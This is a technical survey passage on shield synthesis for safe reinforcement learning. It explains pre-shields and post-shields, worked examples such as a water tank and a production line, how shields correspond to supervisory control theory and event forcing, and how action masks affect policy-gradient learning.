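The first part contains the states in which nothing has broken the specification, and the second contains those in which the environment has done something the abstraction rules out. The system wins automatically in the second part, since the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. (A later section covers incorrect models.) Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations into one error state and all departures from the abstraction into one "paradise" state, which leaves 602 states in the tank's game.

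The fourth step works backwards from the unsafe states. The algorithm starts with all safe states and repeatedly removes those from which the environment can force the play out of the remaining set:

$$W_0 = F^g, \qquad W_{i+1} = \{g \in W_i : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_i\}$$

Here *l* is an observation, *a* is an action, and δ gives the next state of the game. The procedure stops when a round removes no states, and the remaining states form *W*. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone that can fly north or east from cell 4A. In both cases the wind may push it into the building at 5B, so the algorithm removes 4A even though the drone is still undamaged there. According to the survey, the whole computation takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

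The output rule for a pre-shield in state *g* after observation *l* is then

$$\lambda(g,l) = \{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\}$$

This list is never empty as long as the play stays in *W*, because every state in *W* has at least one suitable action for every observation. If the initial state is not in *W*, no shield exists, and the designer has to relax the requirements. The construction has hardly changed since. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) builds pre-shields and post-shields from the same winning strategy and notes that it uses the original papers' method.

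### Why the valve must stay closed above 93 litres

The tank's specification uses levels of 0 and 100 litres, but the finished shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because the valve, once opened, has to stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 6 litres before the valve may close. The level has to stay below 100, which in whole litres means 99 at most, and 99 − 6 = 93. If the valve opened at 94, the agent might have to either let the level reach 100 or close the valve too early, and both are against the rules.

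At the lower end, once the valve closes, it must stay closed for three seconds, and up to 3 litres can flow out in that time. At least 1 litre must remain, so the shield lets the agent close the valve only when the level is 4 litres or more.

The shield thus forbids an action several seconds before anything could go wrong, like the production line's supervisor. It also forbids many actions that would have been safe. If 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out every second, a tank at 94 litres stays at 94 however long the valve is open. But the shield must also guard against the worst case, because the abstraction allows it.

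Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield forbids only the actions it must forbid to guarantee safety. For any forbidden action, they construct an MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action leads to a violation with nonzero probability, whatever the agent does afterwards. A shield that allowed the action would therefore be unsafe in at least one environment it is supposed to cover. This result is relative to the abstraction, so a designer who knew that the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second could write a tighter abstraction and get a more permissive shield.

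### Replacing an action

A post-shield uses the same winning region and replaces the agent's action only if that action does not lead into *W*. The replacement can be any action that leads into *W*, and the designer can choose it in advance. The shield then updates its state with the action that the environment actually received.

This makes the *k*-step recovery periods of the hardware shield unnecessary. A circuit doesn't receive the shield's correction, so it can get out of sync with the shield. In the data-bus example, the shield blocked a transfer that the circuit had started too early, and the circuit continued for several steps as if the transfer were under way. A learning agent observes the new state of the environment after every step, so it bases its next decision on what actually happened.

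Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent give the post-shield a ranked list of actions instead of a single action. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and substitutes one of its own only if every action on the list is unsafe. This leaves more of the decision to the agent. It can also speed up learning, because the agent can update its estimates for every rejected action as well as for the executed one. If the agent ranks three actions and all are unsafe, it can make four updates in one step, one for each rejected action and one for the shield's substitute.

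What should the agent learn about an action that the shield rejected? Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed, and the environment returns a reward. The agent credits this reward to "closed", the action that was carried out. For "open", there are two options:

- The agent gives "open" a penalty. It learns to avoid the action without ever having flooded the tank, but there is no guarantee that its final policy contains no unsafe actions.
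- The agent gives "open" the same reward as "closed". It then has no reason to stop choosing "open", since the shield always turns this into something safe.

With either option, the shield has to stay in place after training. The question doesn't arise with a pre-shield, because the agent can never choose an unsafe action. However, a pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts a restricted list of actions. A post-shield also works with a policy that no longer learns, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

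### Why learning still converges

Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to converge to an optimal policy on any MDP. Although a shield changes what happens when the agent acts, Alshiekh and colleagues argue that the proof still applies, because the shield and the original MDP together form a new MDP.

A state of the new MDP is a pair (*s*, *q*) of an environment state and a shield state. A pre-shield removes the unsafe actions from each state and leaves the transition probabilities unchanged. With a post-shield, all actions remain, but an unsafe action has the same effect as the action that replaces it. In both cases, the probabilities for the next pair depend only on the current pair and the agent's action, as an MDP requires.

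The argument requires that the shield's way of choosing replacements doesn't change over time and that the agent can observe the shield's state. The shield may choose at random, but always with the same probabilities in the same situation. In the tank example, if the agent sees only a level of 50 litres, the action "open" will sometimes open the valve and sometimes do nothing because the valve closed a second ago and has to stay closed. To the agent, the environment then seems to depend on something hidden. The agent doesn't need the shield's state if the rules only exclude certain situations, such as driving into a wall, and the current observation determines the state of the abstraction.

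The policy that the agent converges to is the best one in the new MDP. It may earn less reward than the best policy without a shield, if the unshielded policy takes risks that the abstraction rules out. The argument doesn't establish convergence for agents that use deep neural networks, as most current ones do, because these generally have no convergence proof even without a shield.

### The experiments of 2017

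Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on five small tasks. In three of them, the agent uses Q-learning and keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state. In the other two, a neural network (a deep Q-network) replaces the table.

| Task | Safety rules | Learning method | Time to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot in a 9×9 grid | No crashes; no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | Q-learning | 2 s |
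| Robot in a 15×9 grid | No crashes into walls or a moving opponent | Q-learning | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | Deep Q-network | 2 s |
| Atari game *Seaquest* | Surface before the oxygen runs out; don't surface with enough oxygen and no rescued divers | Deep Q-network | – |
| Water tank | As above | Q-learning and the related method SARSA | Under 1 s |

In the grid worlds, the robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order. Only robots without a shield had negative rewards, and robots with a shield tended to learn faster. In the larger grid, the only robot to find the optimal path used a post-shield, ranked three actions, and received no penalty for rejected ones. Robots that ranked a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths. In the smaller grid, a large penalty kept the robot without a shield from reaching the maximum reward.

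The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The shield's only input was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In *Seaquest*, where the player steers a submarine, the shield prevented all violations but made no difference to the score. In the water tank task, agents found an optimal policy with and without a shield, but much sooner with one.

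These results show that the method works, but the tasks were easy for it. The abstractions of the grid worlds were exact, so the shield contained a complete model of the dangers that the unshielded robot had to discover by trial and error. Some of the gain in learning speed presumably comes from this prior knowledge. In *Seaquest*, the agent saw only the screen, while the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers directly from the simulator. A real robot would have to measure such quantities with sensors, which could be wrong.

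### A drone that tries to collide

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates a shield in a more demanding environment. An agent again flies the delivery drone over a grid, but now a second drone shares the airspace. The shield's model treats the second drone as an opponent that does everything it can to cause a collision. A move that is safe against this opponent is safe against any behaviour of the second drone that the model allows, so computing the shield doesn't require predicting what that drone's pilot will do.

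The agent used a masked version of proximal policy optimization, a common deep learning method. It received a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for violating safety, and a small penalty for every step. Over five runs, the agent with a pre-shield never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time that the unshielded agent needed. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. According to the survey, the shield helps because it handles the hard part of the task, which is avoiding the second drone.

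Such worst-case shields have since become easier to build. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write that few reinforcement learning researchers use shields, mainly because convenient software is lacking. Their library, TempestPy, computes a shield from a model and passes it to the learning program as an action mask. For a worst-case guarantee, the user replaces the random events in the model with an opponent's choices. The user still has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states.

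*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best current methods can handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. One way to reduce the number of states is to leave out everything that is irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination.

### Continuous systems

The construction so far needs a finite number of states, but physical quantities such as speed and height vary continuously. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* therefore divides the continuous space into a grid of cells, so that the safety game can be played on the cells. In its main example, a player has to keep a ball bouncing. The player may hit the ball every 0.1 seconds, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground. Each cell covers a small range of heights and velocities. An action is safe in a cell if it can lead only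 to safe cells, and a cell is safe if the ball hasn't stopped there and at least one action is safe.

The hard part is finding which cells an action can lead to. In general, no algorithm can decide this for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, such as a bounce. The researchers therefore simulate the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and record where it ends up. With 3.6 million cells and 16 points per cell, this took 19 minutes. A rigorous method, which computes a set certain to contain every possible outcome, took 41 hours.

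The faster method does not prove safety, because the simulations can miss a dangerous outcome between the sampled points. This happened with a coarser grid of 900,000 cells and only 4 points per cell, where tests found a run in which the ball stopped. With 16 points per cell, a million test runs with random actions produced no failure on either grid. The researchers conclude from this, with 99% confidence, that a run has at least a 99.9999% chance of being safe.

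They also compared agents trained with a shield and agents given one only after training. They call these pre-shielding and post-shielding, so their "post-shield" never affects learning. In a task where a car has to follow another closely without hitting it, the agent trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, compared with 11,371 for the other. The agent trained without a shield had learned a policy that relied on unsafe actions, so the shield kept interrupting it.

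Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, turned the method into an automatic tool that also handles systems in which the agent acts at irregular intervals. Storing a list of allowed actions for millions of cells takes a lot of memory, so the tool merges neighbouring cells with the same list and stores the result as a decision tree. The user has to decide whether leaving the grid counts as safe. If it counts as unsafe, the shield for the bouncing ball also forbids hitting a ball that is already very fast.

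*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) does not need a grid. It translates numerical conditions in the rules into true-or-false statements, so the usual safety game can be used. In its example, the environment supplies a whole number *x* and the agent answers with a whole number *y*. If *x* is below 10, the next *y* must be above 9. If *x* is at least 10, the current *y* must not exceed *x*. Suppose *x* is 5 and then 10, and the agent answers the 10 with 11. The first rule requires *y* to be above 9 and the second requires it to be at most 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both. Unlike a shield computed from sampled simulations, this one comes with a proof that it enforces the rules, provided that the numerical conditions belong to a class that an algorithm can decide.

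Shields are harder to compute for rules about how fast something changes, because the current state isn't enough to check them. Whether a car has braked too sharply, for example, depends on its last few positions. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the most permissive shield for such rules by playing the game on short histories instead of single states. With |*S*| states, |*A*| actions and a rule about the *k*-th rate of change (*k* = 1 for speed, 2 for acceleration), the time grows in proportion to $|S|^{k+1} \cdot |A|$. With 1,000 positions and three actions, computing a shield that limits acceleration would take on the order of three billion steps. The algorithm can skip most of these histories, which can never occur because a physical object moves only a short distance in each time step.

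## Is a shield the same thing as a supervisor?

A pre-shield is a supervisor if it observes every relevant event, it enforces a safety specification, and the agent and the environment take turns. It is then the most permissive supervisor that keeps the system safe and always leaves the agent at least one action. A post-shield allows the same safe actions, but it also replaces unsafe ones, which no supervisor in the original theory can do.

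### Matching the terms

The two fields have different names for most of the same parts:

| Supervisory control | Shielding |
|---|---|
| controllable event | action of the agent |
| uncontrollable event | response of the environment, which the shield receives as an observation |
| plant | abstraction |
| combined states of plant and specification | states of the safety game |
| states that survive the removal algorithm | winning region |
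| set of events allowed next | list of safe actions |
| maximal permissiveness | minimum interference |
| no supervisor exists if the initial state is gone | no shield exists if the initial state is outside the winning region |

A plant generates every event, including the controllable ones, so it corresponds to the environment together with an agent that might choose any action. The abstraction fits this description because it covers the environment's responses to every action the agent could take. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* similarly describes the shield as a high-level controller that disables some actions of a lower-level controller, the agent.

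A plant automaton has no transitions for events that cannot occur, while the safety game has them lead to a "paradise" state in which the system has already won. To compare the two, we can treat paradise as one more safe state of the plant.

A supervisor's decision may depend on the whole string of events so far, while a shield uses only the current state of the game and the latest observation. This difference doesn't affect what they can permit. Ehlers and colleagues prove that once the specification is part of the plant, the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor makes the same decision after any two strings that lead to the same state, because the state determines everything that can still happen.

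### Why the two computations agree

Each round of the safety game leads from a state *g*, through an observation *l* and an action *a*, to the state δ(*g*, *l*, *a*). We can rewrite the game as a plant by splitting each round into two events:

$$g \xrightarrow{\;l\;} (g,l) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} \delta(g,l,a)$$

The observation is uncontrollable and the action is controllable. The specification is that the plant never enters an unsafe state of the game.

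Suppose we ask only for safety and run the removal algorithm of supervisory control on this plant. The algorithm removes the unsafe states and then checks whether an uncontrollable event leads from any remaining state to a removed one. None does, because the plant can enter an unsafe state only through an action, and a supervisor can forbid every action. The algorithm therefore stops immediately. The resulting supervisor forbids an action only if the next state is unsafe, and it doesn't plan any further ahead. If every action leads to an unsafe state, it forbids them all.

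Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The supervisor just described would let the car continue at full speed until neither braking nor steering could save it, and would then forbid both. In the model, no further event occurs, so the car never goes over the edge, but a real car would keep moving regardless of what the software forbids.

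Shields therefore have to satisfy a condition that supervisors do not. Alshiekh and colleagues count a shield as correct only if it offers the agent at least one action in every step. A supervisor must allow all uncontrollable events, but it may forbid all controllable ones. So if the car starts too close to the cliff, the model has a supervisor but no shield.

Supervisory control can express the extra condition as a case of nonblocking, the requirement that the plant can always still reach a marked state. We mark the states *g* in which a round starts and leave the states (*g*, *l*) unmarked. An action is the only way out of (*g*, *l*), so a nonblocking supervisor has to allow at least one action after every observation. The removal algorithm now goes further:

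- It removes (*g*, *l*) if every action leads from there to a removed state, since the supervisor would have to forbid them all.
- It removes *g* if some observation *l* leads from there to a removed state (*g*, *l*), since the supervisor cannot forbid observations.

The algorithm thus removes *g* if, after some observation, every action leads to a removed state. The computation of the winning region applies the same test, since it keeps *g* only if for every observation some action leads to a remaining state. Both start by removing the unsafe states and continue until nothing changes, so they keep the same set of round-start states, the winning region *W*. The supervisor then forbids the action *a* after the observation *l* exactly when δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) lies outside *W*, and the pre-shield leaves *a* off its list under the same condition.

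The argument holds whether the agent or the environment moves first. In the drone example from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the agent moves first and the wind responds. An action is then safe if every response leads to a state the algorithm has not removed, and the algorithm removes any state that has no safe action.

The match also provides a second proof of minimum interference, which doesn't need the MDPs Alshiekh and colleagues constructed for theirs. In supervisory control, the result follows because the union of controllable languages is controllable.

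All three conditions are necessary for the argument. A shield that missed some observations could not determine the current state (*g*, *l*). A specification that isn't a safety property cannot be reduced to a set of unsafe states. If the agent and the environment did not take turns, the environment could act while the agent was choosing, so uncontrollable events would also lead out of (*g*, *l*).

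### The reduction by Ehlers and colleagues

Shields come from reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science that computes controllers from specifications, usually in temporal logic. Reactive synthesis had a formal link to supervisory control before anyone published a shield for a learning agent. *Bridging the Gap between Supervisory Control and Reactive Synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2014) connected the basic problems of the two fields. The journal version with the proofs appeared online in 2016. According to Ehlers and colleagues, the fields had developed largely independently for three decades.

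Their result translates a supervisory control problem into a reactive synthesis problem. The original problem is to find the maximally permissive nonblocking supervisor that keeps a plant within a specification. They first make the specification part of the plant by running the plant side by side with an automaton for the specification and marking a combined state only if both automata mark their part of it. A string that breaks the specification can then never lead to a marked state, so any nonblocking supervisor has to prevent it, and nonblocking is the only requirement left.

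The next step turns the plant into a game graph. In each plant state *x*, a strategy selects one or more moves from a list. The list contains "allow *c*" for every controllable event *c* that the plant can generate in *x*, and also "allow nothing". The environment then determines what happens:

- After "allow *c*", the next event can be *c* or any uncontrollable event that is possible in *x*.
- After "allow nothing", it can only be an uncontrollable event. If none is possible, the plant stays in *x*.

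In temporal logic, the requirement on the strategy is

$$AG\,EF\,\mathit{acc}$$

where *acc* is true in the marked states. *AG* means "in every state that the game can reach", and *EF* means "there is a way to reach a state where". The whole formula therefore says that a marked state always remains reachable.

Ehlers and colleagues prove that the maximally permissive supervisor for the plant corresponds exactly to the maximally permissive strategy for this game, and that each can be computed from the other. If the plant has *n* states and *m* controllable events, the game has *n*(*m* + 2) states, so the translation takes polynomial time.

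The proof covers only finite strings of events. It assumes that the plant and the specification are finite deterministic automata, that a single supervisor observes every event, and that the specification respects the plant's marked states. For example, suppose the plant can generate *c* and then *c* again, and a task counts as completed after either one. The proof doesn't cover a specification that accepts *cc* but not *c*, because a supervisor can't "unmark" the state after the first *c*.

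Ehlers and colleagues explain that the translation goes in only one direction because many specifications in reactive synthesis have no maximally permissive solution. For instance, if a controller must eventually reach some state, any strategy that limits the delay is less permissive than one with a longer limit, and a strategy with no limit may never reach it.

The game also differs from a shield's game in two ways. First, "allow nothing" is always available, so a strategy in this game can forbid every controllable event, as a supervisor can. A shield can do this only if the agent has a harmless action such as "wait". Second, after "allow *c*", an uncontrollable event may occur instead of *c*, whereas in a shield's game the chosen action always happens. The reduction therefore shows that supervisory control problems are games of the kind used in reactive synthesis, but not that every shield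 is a supervisor.

Ehlers and colleagues also called for case studies that use both frameworks, since existing ones had each used only one. In *Comparative Case Studies of Reactive Synthesis and Supervisory Control*, Ramezani, Krook and colleagues (2019) modelled two examples in both TuLiP, a reactive synthesis tool, and Supremica, a supervisory control tool, and computed controllers with each. They write that the technical details of the two approaches differ significantly. They compare how an engineer arrives at the models, and how the examples and algorithms affect the modelling choices. Their comparison is therefore more informative about the work of moving a problem from one framework to the other than about whether the resulting controllers permit the same behaviour.

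### Forbidding and forcing

Ehlers and colleagues describe their coffee machine in both supervisory control and reactive synthesis. The supervisor leaves the choice of recipe to the machine, whereas the controller in reactive synthesis receives the button press as an input and switches the grinder and the brewer on and off itself.

The specification for this controller requires the machine to grind for two steps and then brew for three steps without grinding whenever a customer presses the button. No controller can satisfy it, because if the customer presses the button in two successive steps, the first press requires the grinder to be off in the third step and the second press requires it to be on. The designer has to let the machine delay the second cup or assume that nobody presses the button while the machine is running. A supervisor never has such conflicting obligations, because it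 can't make the machine grind.

A learning agent is more like the controller, since the action it chooses does happen. A pre-shield only forbids actions, but if it forbids all except one, it in effect forces an event, because the agent has to take the remaining action before the environment's next move.

This can make a shield more permissive than a supervisor, as the production line with two machines shows. There, the supervisor had to prevent machine 1 from starting ($a_1$) whenever the one-place buffer was full, because machine 1 might finish ($b_1$) before machine 2 started and collected the part ($a_2$).

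Now suppose that an agent runs the line in turns. In each turn, it starts machine 1, starts machine 2 or waits, and then the environment determines which jobs finish. Suppose also that a job takes at least one full turn, so that no machine can finish in the turn in which it starts. If the buffer is full and both machines are idle, the shield can allow $a_1$:

1. The agent starts machine 1, which cannot finish in this turn.
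2. At the start of the next turn, machine 1 is working and the buffer is still full. If the agent waited, machine 1 might finish and the buffer would overflow. The shield therefore leaves $a_2$ as the only action.
3. The agent starts machine 2, which empties the buffer. If machine 1 now finishes, there is room for its part.

This plan fails if machine 2 is already working when the agent wants to start machine 1. Machine 2 may still be busy in the next turn, and then the agent would have no way to empty the buffer in time. When the buffer is full, the supervisor and the shield therefore compare as follows:

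| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Supervisor | Shield with turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | forbids $a_1$ | allows $a_1$, $a_2$ and waiting |
| working | idle | never lets this happen | allows only $a_2$ |
| idle | working | forbids $a_1$ | forbids $a_1$ |
| working | working | never lets this happen | never lets this happen |

When the buffer is empty, the supervisor and the shield both forbid only $a_2$. The supervisor keeps six of the eight combined states and the shield keeps seven, so machine 1 spends less time idle under the shield. The original supervisor cannot allow $a_1$ when the buffer is full, because the plant could then generate $b_1$ before $a_2$. Forbidding every other controllable event wouldn't help, because that doesn't make machine 2 start.

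The extra permission depends on machine 1 not being able to finish in the turn in which it starts. If it could, the shield would also have to forbid $a_1$ whenever the buffer is full. If the real machines didn't wait for the agent's turn, the shield's guarantee would fail, because machine 1 could finish while the agent was still choosing.

This example doesn't contradict the equivalence between pre-shields and supervisors, which assumed a plant with turns. A control engineer could add the turns and the minimum job time to the plant, with "wait" as a controllable event. The supervisor for that plant would keep the same seven states by forbidding "wait". But forbidding "wait" only has an effect if something then starts machine 2, as the agent does in a shielded loop.

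### Forcible events

Control theorists themselves added forcing to the theory. *Control of Discrete Event Processes with Forced Events*, by Golaszewski and Ramadge, extended the 1987 model to include forced events. It also extended the definition of a controllable language and gave necessary and sufficient conditions for a controller to achieve a given behaviour. In the timed model of *Supervisory control of timed discrete-event systems* (Brandin and Wonham, 1994), a forcible event is one that can pre-empt the next tick of a global clock. Similarly, an agent that acts in fixed time steps takes its action before the clock moves on.

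Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, work out a version without clocks. They point out that the control software in many real installations does force events, so the original theory permits less than it could. The designer specifies which events are forcible, independently of which are controllable. Crossing the street is both, because a pedestrian can speed up in front of a slow car or decide not to cross. Landing a plane is forcible but uncontrollable, because a controller can make the plane land within some period but can't keep it in the air forever.

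After each string, a supervisor of this kind has two options. It can allow a set of events as before, which must include all the uncontrollable ones. Or it can select a set of forcible events, one of which then occurs before anything else can. Reniers and Cai call a specification *K* forcibly controllable if at least one of the following holds after every string σ in $\overline{K}$, the set of beginnings of allowed strings:

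- Every uncontrollable event that the plant can generate after σ keeps the string in $\overline{K}$.
- Some forcible event keeps the string in $\overline{K}$, and no event that isn't forcible does.

A specification is forcibly controllable if, after each string it allows, either no uncontrollable event can break it, which is the ordinary controllability condition, or the supervisor can pre-empt any such event by forcing another. Reniers and Cai prove that a nonblocking supervisor with forcing can achieve a nonempty specification exactly when the specification is forcibly controllable. Unions of forcibly controllable languages are also forcibly controllable, so every specification still has a largest enforceable part.

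In the production line, we can make $a_2$ forcible. If machine 1 is working, the buffer is full and machine 2 is idle, $b_1$ would cause an overflow, but the supervisor can force $a_2$ first. The algorithm no longer has to remove this state, but it still has to remove the state in which both machines are working and the buffer is full, since machine 2 cannot start while it is busy. The supervisor therefore keeps the same seven states as the shield and forbids $a_1$ only if the buffer is full and machine 2 is working. In this example, a forcible $a_2$ has the same effect as the agent's turns.

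When computing such a supervisor, the algorithm of Reniers and Cai may keep a state because a forcible event can pre-empt a violation there. If that event later turns out to lead to a removed state, the supervisor has to forbid it, and the event can no longer pre-empt the violation. The algorithm therefore keeps a list of the states that rely on forcing, and removes a state from the plant once all its forcible events are unusable.

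We could instead build forcing into the plant and use the ordinary algorithm, much as we could build the agent's turns into the production line. Reniers and Cai mention an earlier, informal argument that this is always possible. However, this approach may add states, and the engineer has to change the state graph of the whole plant instead of the models of individual machines.

Reniers and Cai also describe an approach called "supervised control" that closely resembles a pre-shield with an agent. A supervisor disables some events, and a separate controller forces some of the remaining events. In all four case studies of that approach, the researchers assumed the controller could force every controllable event. Shielding makes the same assumption about an agent's actions.

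### Where the match breaks down

Post-shields only partly match supervisors. A post-shield lets an action through exactly when the action is on the pre-shield's list, so supervisory control theory covers which actions it rejects. The theory doesn't cover how it chooses a replacement, because the shield then forces a single event. Reniers and Cai warn that a maximally permissive supervisor generally doesn't exist if it can force only one event at a time. Their supervisor avoids this problem by selecting a set of forcible events and leaving the final choice open.

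A plant from their paper shows why. It can generate either of two forcible events, $f_1$ and $f_2$, or an uncontrollable event *u*, which the specification forbids. The supervisor must therefore force $f_1$ or $f_2$, and forcing one excludes the other. Both choices are safe, but neither permits everything the other does. A post-shield faces the same kind of choice when it has rejected an unsafe action and two safe ones are available. Minimum interference determines only when the shield intervenes, so the designer needs another criterion for choosing the replacement, such as similarity to the agent's choice.

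The *k*-stabilising shields that Bloem and colleagues designed for hardware in 2015 are even further from supervisors. A supervised plant only generates events that the supervisor allows, so the two follow the same sequence of events. A *k*-stabilising shield corrects a circuit that may continue as if its wrong output had gone through, and the shield must return control to the circuit within *k* steps. Supervisory control has no equivalent limit, because its requirements concern which strings a supervisor permits, not how long it overrides another component.

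Shields with probabilistic guarantees also differ from the supervisors of the basic theory. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, such a shield allows an action if the agent can afterwards keep the risk of an unsafe state below a threshold for a certain number of steps. In the basic theory of supervisors, an event that leads to a violation once in a million runs counts the same as one that does so in half of all runs.

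Shields for liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, may have to force actions as well as forbid them. If a drone must eventually reach its destination, a shield that only forbids actions can keep the drone from draining its battery on the way, but can't make it arrive. Unless the designer can assume that the agent will eventually try every allowed action, the shield has to force an action at some point. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that any such intervention may be premature, because the agent might have reached the destination later without help.

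## How does an action mask differ from a supervisor?

An action mask can convey a supervisor's decisions to a learning agent. But most masks come from simpler sources and guarantee nothing about what happens after the next step.

### What a mask does to the scores

The softmax function converts the scores $l_i$ of an agent's actions into probabilities:

$$\pi(a_i) = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

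In the example from Huang and Ontañón, four actions have equal scores and the third is invalid. The mask replaces the third score, $l_3$, with a huge negative number, so $e^{l_3}$ is practically zero and the other three probabilities rise from 0.25 to about 0.33.

The mask also affects what the agent learns. After an action, the learning algorithm changes the scores in the direction of the policy gradient, which makes actions with high returns more likely. Suppose the agent chooses the first action and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is then 1 minus the action's probability for the chosen action, and minus the probability for every other action:

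| | Action 1 (chosen) | Action 2 | Action 3 (invalid) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| With a mask | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

With the mask, the score of the invalid action doesn't change. With a penalty, the agent has to choose the invalid action to learn anything about it. If it does and receives −1, the gradient is −0.75 for that action and 0.25 for each of the other three.

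An action mask changes the agent's scores from outside, but Huang and Ontañón prove that the masked gradient is still the correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In each state, the mask either leaves a score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, as the policy gradient theorem requires.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested this in μRTS, a minimal real-time strategy game. The agent received a reward of 1 for each unit of resources it harvested and another 1 for bringing it back to base. In every step, the agent first had to select the map cell of the unit to command. Usually only two cells contained a suitable unit, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. The mask covered only this selection and the choice of attack targets, so the agent could still make other invalid choices.

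Agents with a mask solved the task on all four maps and found their first reward within 0.1% of the training time, while agents penalized for invalid actions took between 0.4% and 3.4%. On the smallest map, a penalty of 0.01 eventually worked as well as the mask; with a penalty of 1, the agent took no invalid actions but also earned no reward, apparently because it had learned not to explore.

They also tried a naive version of masking, where the agent samples from the masked probabilities but updates its scores as if there were no mask. In the example with four actions, this would lower the third score even though the agent never chose that action. The returns were about as good as with proper masking, but the policy changed much more abruptly between updates, and on the largest map training took 49% of the available time instead of 18%.

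Finally, they removed the mask after training. The average return dropped from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest, where the agent selected an invalid cell about 150 times in an episode of at most 200 steps. This can happen because, as *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* points out, the gradient lowers the score of a valid action that turns out badly but doesn't lower the score of a masked action. Without the mask, an invalid action may score higher than a mediocre valid one.

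### Why agents without masks forget useful actions

Huang and Ontañón showed that masking is sound and that it helps, but they did not explain why agents without masks do so badly. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*. Suppose an agent has to walk along a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend". In the corridor, "descend" is useless, so every update there lowers its score. The neural network uses the same parameters for all states, so the score also falls at the staircase, which the agent has not reached yet. By the time the agent arrives, it hardly ever tries "descend".

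For an action *a* that is valid in an unvisited state *s*\*, they prove that after *T* training steps

$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where *n* is the number of actions. $K_T$ is a sum with one positive term per training step, and the terms are larger if the network represents *s*\* and the visited states in similar ways. With 43 actions, the probability starts at 0.023, and the bound falls below 0.0001 once $K_T$ reaches 5.5.

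The proof assumes that the features the network extracts from a state stay fixed during training, which isn't true of deep networks. But the predicted collapse occurred in Craftax, a game with 43 actions in which the player crafts tools and explores dungeons. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" on a staircase fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million. With a mask, it stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

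The agents without a mask did recover, though. With the largest of the three network designs, they finished with a return of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for agents with a mask. This gap is far smaller than the one in μRTS, where training lasted only 500,000 steps. In Craftax, then, the mask seems mostly to save training time.

Removing the mask after training hurt performance much more in Craftax, where the return fell from 45.6 to −0.9, than in μRTS. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict which actions are valid while it was learning with the true mask. Agents that used the predicted mask at first reached a return of only 21.2. This rose to 43.2 when training weighted each prediction error by how much it would change the agent's behaviour. The predictions were 99% accurate, which is enough for a game but not for a safety rule that must never fail.

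### Where the list comes from

The calculation with the scores is the same whatever the reason for removing an action. What a mask can guarantee depends on how the designer obtained the list:

| Source of the mask | It removes an action if | The designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | the action is impossible in the current state | a list of possible actions for each state |
| One-step check | the action breaks the specification at once | the specification and the current situation |
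| Supervisor or shield | nothing could reliably prevent a violation after the action | the specification and a model of what can happen next |

A mask based on the rules of a game has no counterpart in supervisory control, because the plant already excludes impossible events and the supervisor doesn't need to forbid them. Reinforcement learning programs need this kind of mask because they usually give the agent the same list of actions in every state.

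Researchers don't always separate these sources. Zabounidis and colleagues call an action valid if it is both possible and safe, which rules out both descending where there are no stairs and walking into lava. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes masks as excluding actions that are irrelevant, unavailable or unsafe. Masks can also remove actions that are merely unpromising. *Reducing Action Space for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) selects actions by their estimated effects, and *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) uses human expertise. If the estimate or the expert is wrong, such a mask can remove the best action.

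### When checking one step is enough

In the production line with two machines and a one-place buffer, a one-step mask lets machine 1 start while the buffer is full, because starting breaks no rule. Machine 1 may then finish before machine 2 has emptied the buffer, and no mask can prevent the overflow because finishing is uncontrollable.

A one-step mask is enough if the specification is controllable, meaning that no uncontrollable event can violate it after an allowed initial sequence of events. Otherwise, the designer can apply the one-step check to the largest controllable part of the specification. A supervisor is therefore a one-step mask for a specification that may be stricter than the original.

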